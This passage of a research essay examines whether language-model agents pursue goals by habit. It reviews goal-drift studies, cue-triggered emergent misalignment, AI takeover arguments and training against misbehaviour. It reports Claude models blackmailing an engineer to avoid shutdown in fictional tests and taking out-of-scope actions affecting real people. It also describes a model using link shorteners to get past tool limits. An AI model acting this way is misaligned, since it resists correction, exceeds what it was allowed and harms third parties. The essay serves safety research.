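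They were still more accurate with the formerly well-rewarded rule (an odds ratio of 1.15) and about 1.7% faster. While rewards were available, they had also been slightly slower to apply another rule in blocks that included the well-rewarded one, but this difference disappeared in the test.

This counts against a strong version of the idea that goals can be habitual, but the test was indirect. The cue told participants which rule to use, so the experiment measured how well they carried out an assigned goal more than which goal they would choose. Training was also short compared with how long people practice everyday habits. Ballard and colleagues give addiction as a possible real-world example of a habitual goal, since a person may keep inventing new ways to get a drug.

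### Devaluing a goal

To test for a habitual goal, an experimenter has to change both the route and the value of the destination.

| What controls behaviour | The usual route closes | The goal becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual action | Keeps trying the usual route | Keeps taking the usual route |
| Habitual goal with planned means | Finds another route | Keeps finding routes to the goal |
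| Goal-directed control of both | Finds another route | Gives up the goal |

The devaluation test suggested for the corner-seeking maze agent could do this, and adding a cue would show whether the situation triggers the goal. Suppose an agent learns to fetch a blue object whenever a bell rings, and blue objects then become worthless in separate training without the bell. An agent with a habitual goal would ignore blue objects when there was no bell, but would plan a route around an obstacle to reach one when the bell rang.

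Such an agent would meet only half of the standard definition of goal-directed action, because it adjusts when an action stops leading to the outcome but not when the outcome loses its value. An agent that relies on the successor representation has the opposite weakness, since it adjusts when the outcome loses its value but not when the action stops leading to it.

The result also depends on what the experimenter counts as the goal. Reaching the old office was a means of doing a day's work, so if work is counted as the goal, the driver's habitual goal becomes a habitual action. Similarly, a rat with a lever-pressing habit may use different movements to press, so pressing could be counted as a habitual goal. A claim that behaviour is habitual therefore needs to specify which outcome the behaviour is insensitive to.

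### Goal drift in language-model agents

Language-model agents usually receive their goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. Goal drift occurs when an agent moves away from that goal as it works. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on managing a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as minimising emissions. The shares that served this goal were different from those that served the competing goal of profit.

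The researchers scored drift in two ways, each from 0 to 1, by comparing the agent's run with an undisturbed one. Drift through action measures how much less of the available budget the agent put into shares that served the assigned goal. If it put in 60%, compared with 80% in the undisturbed run, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction measures how much more of the final portfolio consisted of shares that served the old goal, because the agent failed to sell them.

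In one experiment, an agent was assigned either profit or low emissions as its goal, then received emails and news articles favoring the other goal over 30 simulated quarters. With a plain system prompt, action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Prompting the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift considerably. Messages were most effective when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. We would expect this if a cue can activate a goal that training has strengthened.

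In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back. Longer periods of pursuing profit led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction, even after 64 quarters.

Not all of this drift looks like pursuit of an old goal. To buy more profitable shares, the agent has to evaluate what is on offer, but failing to sell old ones only requires doing nothing, and scores for inaction were consistently higher than scores for action. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Models tended to drift more when the context contained more of these strings, though the evidence was only suggestive. A model that copies random strings isn't planning towards anything, so some drift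 probably comes from imitating the context.

A test by Menon and colleagues comes closer to showing a habitual goal. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal for another ten. The available shares changed between quarters, so a model could not keep pursuing profit by repeating the same purchases. Models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched.

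The models that kept pursuing profit adapted their methods but did not respond to the new instruction. However, the researchers had changed the prompt without announcing it, and every earlier message still indicated that profit was the goal. A model could have missed the change or judged that the long record was better evidence of what the user wanted. The effect also depends on the setting. When models took over from a drifting agent in a simulated emergency room and had to order a queue of patients, most returned to the assigned goal.

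Drift of this kind depends on the current context, whereas a stored goal value comes from past reward. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied goals that probably come from training. Coding agents worked through 12 tasks under a constraint that favoured one value over another, such as convenience over security. In some runs, the code included comments in favour of the opposite value. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke constraints that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than constraints that protected them, and violations tended to increase as the work went on. Grok Code Fast 1, however, sometimes drifted away from privacy.

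The comments often gave reasons, including warnings about legal penalties, so an agent could have decided that the constraint was a bad idea, and that decision would be goal-directed. Saebo and colleagues had another model look for deliberate violations, and it found many in the runs with comments. The asymmetry is good evidence that trained values influence which goal an agent pursues, but it does not show that the influence is habitual.

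People may have a similar difficulty with assigned goals. In *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, the psychologist Bernhard Hommel notes that participants' own needs and intentions don't support the goals experimenters assign. These goals are likely to conflict with existing ones and be hard to maintain.

### What evaluations of goal-directedness measure

Goal drift evaluations measure whether an agent stays with its assigned goal. Everitt and colleagues instead measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue that goal:

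GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

One can estimate a model's full ability by testing each part of a task separately. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, and the model's measuring skill should allow 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its score is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of the possible 3 cm over random choice. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 by doing as well as that skill allows.

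Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then measured each block only once.

One variation resembles devaluation. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed worse when told that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The model may have been responding to the goal's lower value, or it may have treated the sentence as an instruction to put in less effort.

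*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* measures different signs of goal pursuit in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that had to walk to a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. Probes could recover the goal's approximate position from the model's internal activity. They also helped explain its mistakes, since on average about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map the probes recovered.

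The model also sometimes pursued an object it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The suggested explanation is that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, the key may trigger a goal from training, much as a familiar road can lead someone to drive to their old office. But the effect was small, since over 97% of all moves in these grids were optimal.

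None of these measures shows how the agent came to have its goal. Two models might build towers equally well, one because it has considered the request and what the tower is for, and the other because any mention of blocks triggers tower-building. Both would score highly on use of ability, cope with rearranged blocks and have a decodable goal, but they would respond differently if the user explained that nobody needed the tower any more. Liu and colleagues' experiment with missing task descriptions is a more direct test of how the goal arose, because it removes the stated reason for acting to see whether the agent continues.

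### Whether reasoning makes the choice of goal deliberate

A capable agent is more plausibly modelled as choosing its goals by habit and planning how to reach them than as producing fixed responses. An agent that trades changing shares or debugs unfamiliar code constantly has to find new means, which a stimulus-response association can't do. If such an agent persists with something worthless, the cause is more likely to be the goal it is pursuing than a repeated movement. The evidence for this is still indirect, because the drift experiments changed instructions or added arguments rather than devaluing a goal the agent had learned from reward.

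The contrary view is that an agent able to reason about its goals will also choose them deliberately. Melnikoff and colleagues describe a model of human action that works roughly this way. The agent first proposes an action, then predicts the outcome and how valuable it would be given current goals, and only then accepts or rejects the proposal. An agent that treated goals like this could reject an old goal that came to mind. Kool and colleagues likewise predict that people will rely less on habitual goals when more is at stake, because careful thought is then worth the effort.

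Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with reasoning in the reversal test, which supports this view. Reasoning helped less when models took over from an agent that had already drifted. In that case, the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Deliberately choosing a goal may therefore not be enough to change what an agent does.

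Deliberation also has to start from some set of options. *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016) reports eight experiments in which an option's general past value largely determined whether it came to mind, while its value for the task at hand guided the final choice. Options with a high past value kept coming to mind even when the task ruled them out. So a person can choose carefully among the options that come to mind by habit and never consider a better goal that was not among them.

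An agent also needs a way to decide when to reconsider its goal. If that decision always required careful thought, the agent would first have to think about whether to think, and so on without end. Kool and colleagues raise this problem for theories of how people choose between habit and planning, and propose that people make the choice using a simple learned estimate. Even an agent that reasons well about its goals might therefore depend on habit to decide when to reason about them. The driver could have quickly worked out that her office had moved, but nothing on the road prompted her to think about it.

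## Whether habit-like policies are safer than goal-directed agents

A highly capable agent that planned well in pursuit of an unwanted goal could do serious damage, and many worries about AI systems taking control from people concern such agents. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of these worries, identifies two assumptions behind them. One is that training gives an AI preferences about outcomes that hold in every context and extend beyond its current task. The other is that the AI plans to bring those outcomes about. A policy made up entirely of habits would satisfy neither assumption, so it might seem safer.

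### The argument for habits

The argument has three premises:

1. A habit involves no search for new means, so it gives a policy no reason to seek power or resist correction.
2. A habit runs only in situations like those in which it formed.
3. Its failures are therefore local, and developers can find and fix them one at a time.

The first premise depends on a contrast between habits and planning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a man leading a long campaign to prevent nuclear war. He refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer if he stopped caring about it. An AI with plans for the distant future would have the same reason to stop its developers from changing its goals. A rat that presses a lever out of habit has no such reason to avoid retraining.

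*Two Tales of AI Takeover* illustrates the second premise with a rat that has learned to take three steps and push a lever when a note sounds. An experimenter then starts the rat six steps away. If it repeats its three steps and paws the air, it achieves nothing. A rat that walked all six steps would be flexible. The essay distinguishes flexibility from internal coherence, which means that the parts of a system all work towards the same end. An agent whose goals kept changing could be flexible without being coherent.

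Since few useful agents could consist only of habits, the argument matters mainly for deciding which parts of an agent's behaviour should be habitual.

### Harm without a plan

A habit can persist even when it becomes harmful. Suppose an agent has learned to delete old log files after every job, and then an accident makes those logs important evidence. A habitual agent would keep deleting them, while an agent that predicted the effect on the investigation and valued the investigation would stop. If a company runs ten thousand copies of the habitual agent with the same weights, they will all delete their logs, so even a narrow failure would be widespread.

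A policy can also resist correction out of habit. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Its main explanation is that the models' safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation with tools, the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AIs. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

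A model could therefore resist shutdown because the situation resembles a story in which an AI resists it. The model's written reasoning is not enough to tell whether it is imitating such a story or planning toward a goal. One model wrote that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve its main goal. A planner would reason this way, but so do AIs in stories.

Whether habits make correction easier depends on the kind of correction. A habit involves no plan for avoiding retraining, but it may persist after someone explains that the action is now wrong. Some language agents, for example, carried on after their task had changed. A goal-directed agent might respond to the explanation immediately but try to avoid retraining.

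Retraining can also fail when the model does not resist it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that removing bad examples from training data often leaves the unwanted behaviour in place. They traced two behaviours in a version of Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in the fictional scenario, largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, the behaviours remained when the examples were dropped but disappeared when a different teacher answered the same prompts. Developers may therefore need to know where a behaviour came from before they can fix it.

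### Misbehaviour that needs a trigger

If a habit runs only in familiar situations, tests in other situations will miss it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar problem in language models. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, models that learn to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

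Developers can apparently fix this by training on ordinary examples, either alongside the bad examples or after them. Another method is to present the bad behaviour as acceptable during training, for instance by having the user ask for insecure code to use in a class. Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained in these ways on open-ended questions, with and without a cue from the training.

| Model and training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without cue | Misaligned answers with cue |
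|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | Boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chats | Request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of preparing class materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |

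The cue limited when the models misbehaved but not how, since their answers included kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training. This counts against the third premise, because a failure with a narrow trigger can still have broad effects.

Some triggers depended more on wording than on meaning. In one experiment, the researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The instruction was meant to account for the answers and so keep the model from taking on the character more generally. Without the instruction, seven of the ten copies gave Hitler as their name in at most 1% of responses. With it, the copies in the main analysis did so nearly every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the name at substantial rates, although these varied between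 copies. All of the test prompts kept the unusual answer format from training.

Training a model on its own responses narrowed the range of instructions that triggered misaligned answers. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when given the exact training instruction, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's responses. Similar and opposite instructions no longer had any effect.

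Nobody devalued an outcome in these experiments, and the answers were too varied to come from a fixed link between a cue and a response. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the cue activates a different character, which resembles a situation triggering a goal that an agent then pursues flexibly. The small rate after 10,000 ordinary chats suggests that further training can remove most of the problem. But a developer who tested that model only without the cue would have seen no sign of what remained.

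### Whether bundles of habits stay bundles

If a trained policy starts as a bundle of habits and context-dependent goals, longer tasks may make it more coherent. A coding agent might have one habit of adding checks when a program crashes and another of deleting checks when a program runs slowly. In a short task it would probably encounter only one of these problems. In a long one it could add and delete the same checks repeatedly and never finish. Training would then strengthen any computation that resolves the conflict, such as weighing crashes against speed. An agent that could reflect on its own behaviour might notice the conflict and resolve it without more training.

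*Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes, but does not endorse, another argument for coherence. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and a goal of bringing about some outcome may be simpler to represent than a goal of bringing it about only in certain settings, because each restriction is one more thing to represent. Dubiński and colleagues' results partly support this. Models trained only on insecure code misbehaved broadly, and the misbehavior became restricted to coding contexts when the training also included ordinary chats. But a restriction that training rewards can evidently last, since this one held even when only a tenth of the examples were ordinary chats.

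Defenders of shard theory reply that an agent can resolve its internal conflicts without acquiring a single goal. It may develop a general planner that it can use for whatever goal arises in a given situation. Improving this planner helps with all of the agent's goals, so the agent can become more capable without those goals merging. For example, an agent that wants to win a boat race may first have to build a faster boat, and thinking about winning will not help it design the hull.

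Critics answer that reward strengthens the planner only when planning leads to what the developers reward, so the planner will come to serve goals closer and closer to what they reward. This seems right for goals that come up often in training. However, different goals could lead to reward in different tasks, and training puts no pressure on the agent to resolve conflicts that never arise there. The reply from shard theory is therefore a good reason to doubt that competence requires coherence, though it is less convincing for an agent with the ability and time to examine its own goals.

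### Desires that fit the reward too loosely or too closely

Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an AI that plans but is also incoherent. The AI combines a planner that has desires with a simple process that edits them. When a reward is worse than expected, the process makes whatever the planner was thinking about less desirable. Because the process has no understanding of the world, the resulting desires are somewhat inconsistent. The agent may find a plan attractive when it thinks about it in one way and unattractive when it thinks about it in another.

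Such an agent does not necessarily want reward itself. If its desire for candy already predicts the reward from eating candy, no prediction error remains to train a desire for the reward signal. The agent may still protect its existing desires. Incoherence therefore offers less safety than one might hope, because an agent with incoherent desires can still plan well for each of them.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers what happens if the editing of an agent's desires continues for a long time or stops early. If it continues, the desires match the reward more and more closely, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the agent might learn to force people to approve. If the editing stops early, the desires may depend on accidents of training and generalize badly to new situations. Byrnes has no general solution and describes the choice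 as "pick your poison".

An agent might also prevent its desires from being edited, much as a person avoids cigarettes so they never start wanting them. Byrnes expects advanced AIs to protect their desires by default but does not think this is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older.

A policy of fixed habits is an extreme case of early stopping. It cannot learn new ways to exploit a faulty reward, because reward no longer changes it. But it keeps whatever behavior it learned in training, whether or not the developers wanted it.

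Consistent preferences are weak evidence that a system will plan to bring about what it prefers. The language models that Zhou and Ackerman tested did hardly any better work for outcomes they ranked highly than for those they ranked lower, and the maze agents' preferences were probably consistent because the agents simply added up values for colours and shapes.

### Random and systematic errors

If more capable models failed mostly at random, they would be unlikely to pursue an unwanted goal for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by having models attempt the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

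error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose the correct answer is 10:

| Four answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 12, 16, 12, 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
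| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The last model is the most accurate of the three and also the most incoherent. Error-incoherence can therefore rise just because bias has fallen faster than variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficult tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

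The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, as if they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

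Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world usually cannot undo its actions and try again.

These results do not favour the view that models are bundles of habits. An agent that always runs past the coin makes almost entirely systematic errors, whether it acts from habit or pursues a goal. Two habits with different triggers would also look coherent when tested separately, because the measure compares repeated attempts at one task.

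The measure can also classify purposeful behaviour as random. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. If we score those runs as 1 and the others as 0, with 0 as the correct score, squared bias is about 0.04 and variance about 0.17. Error-incoherence is then 0.79, even if the model pursued the data competently in all nine runs. Under this scoring, any failure in a small share of runs counts as mostly incoherent.

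Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Some cases with minimal effects also involved finding new means. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. A habit of repeating fixed actions does not easily explain these cases.

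Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. The setting could have triggered a practised routine for attacking computers, or the models could have planned sensibly from a false belief. If they were planning, clear evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them.

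The 2026 incidents are better evidence about current agents than the error measurements, which come from 2025 models and mostly from questions with known answers. Hägele and colleagues also warn that their conclusion may not hold when the training reward is wrong. As models improve, variance and failures to learn the reward should shrink, so the remaining errors would come mainly from the reward itself.

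### Good conduct as a habit or for reasons

Developers sometimes want a policy to be insensitive to outcomes. For example, an honest agent should stay honest even when lying would benefit it. Byrnes suggests that human compassion is partly insensitive to outcomes in this way. People learn it around others, and they do not unlearn it from the many occasions when they are alone and ignoring others has no bad consequences.

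Habits may not carry over to new situations, which would keep bad habits from spreading but also make good ones unreliable where they matter most. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, argues that an AI has to behave well even where it could succeed in going rogue. Developers can't safely let it practise in those situations, so its good conduct has to carry over from safer ones.

Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in fictional dilemmas, including the blackmail scenario:

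| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in very similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more text | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | About 3 million | About 1% |

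In the last kind of training, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the examples were very different from the test. This model also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test. Training on the right action in one kind of situation thus worked much like forming a habit.

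The advice worked well only after a model had rewritten it to fit Claude's constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the aim is to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

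Giving a model reasons may help because examples alone don't determine what it should learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same statements about which cheeses it preferred. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy later preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

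Li and colleagues then tested explanations and examples together in a scenario where an AI discovers it may be replaced. The combination reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Examples with written reasoning but without the earlier documents reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. The advantage of including the documents may shrink with more examples, since one of the models reached almost zero with or without the documents when it had enough examples with reasoning.

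More detailed rules also improved behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with the more detailed rules.

None of this shows that the models understood the reasons. A model could acquire a habit of writing careful ethical prose whenever it is given a dilemma, and that habit might be enough to produce good behaviour. A version of the devaluation test could help distinguish understanding from habit. Suppose a model learns not to share a file because the file contains patients' names, and someone then removes the names. A model that acts on the reason should now share the file, while one with a habit of refusing would still refuse.

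Researchers also disagree about how well alignment training generalises. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

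These findings are compatible if the result depends heavily on how developers choose the training data, as experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest. But their best results come from older Claude models, and they do not expect such methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

The evidence favours training good conduct both as habit and through reasons. Conduct learned through reasons seems to carry over better to new situations, but a model that acts on reasons can reason its way to an exception, as the motivated reasoning in the 2026 incidents shows. For a few actions that are almost never right, such as blackmail, it is safer for the model to refuse regardless of what it thinks the consequences would be. In other cases, refusing this rigidly would cause harm of its own, and developers would do better to teach the model what its rules are for.
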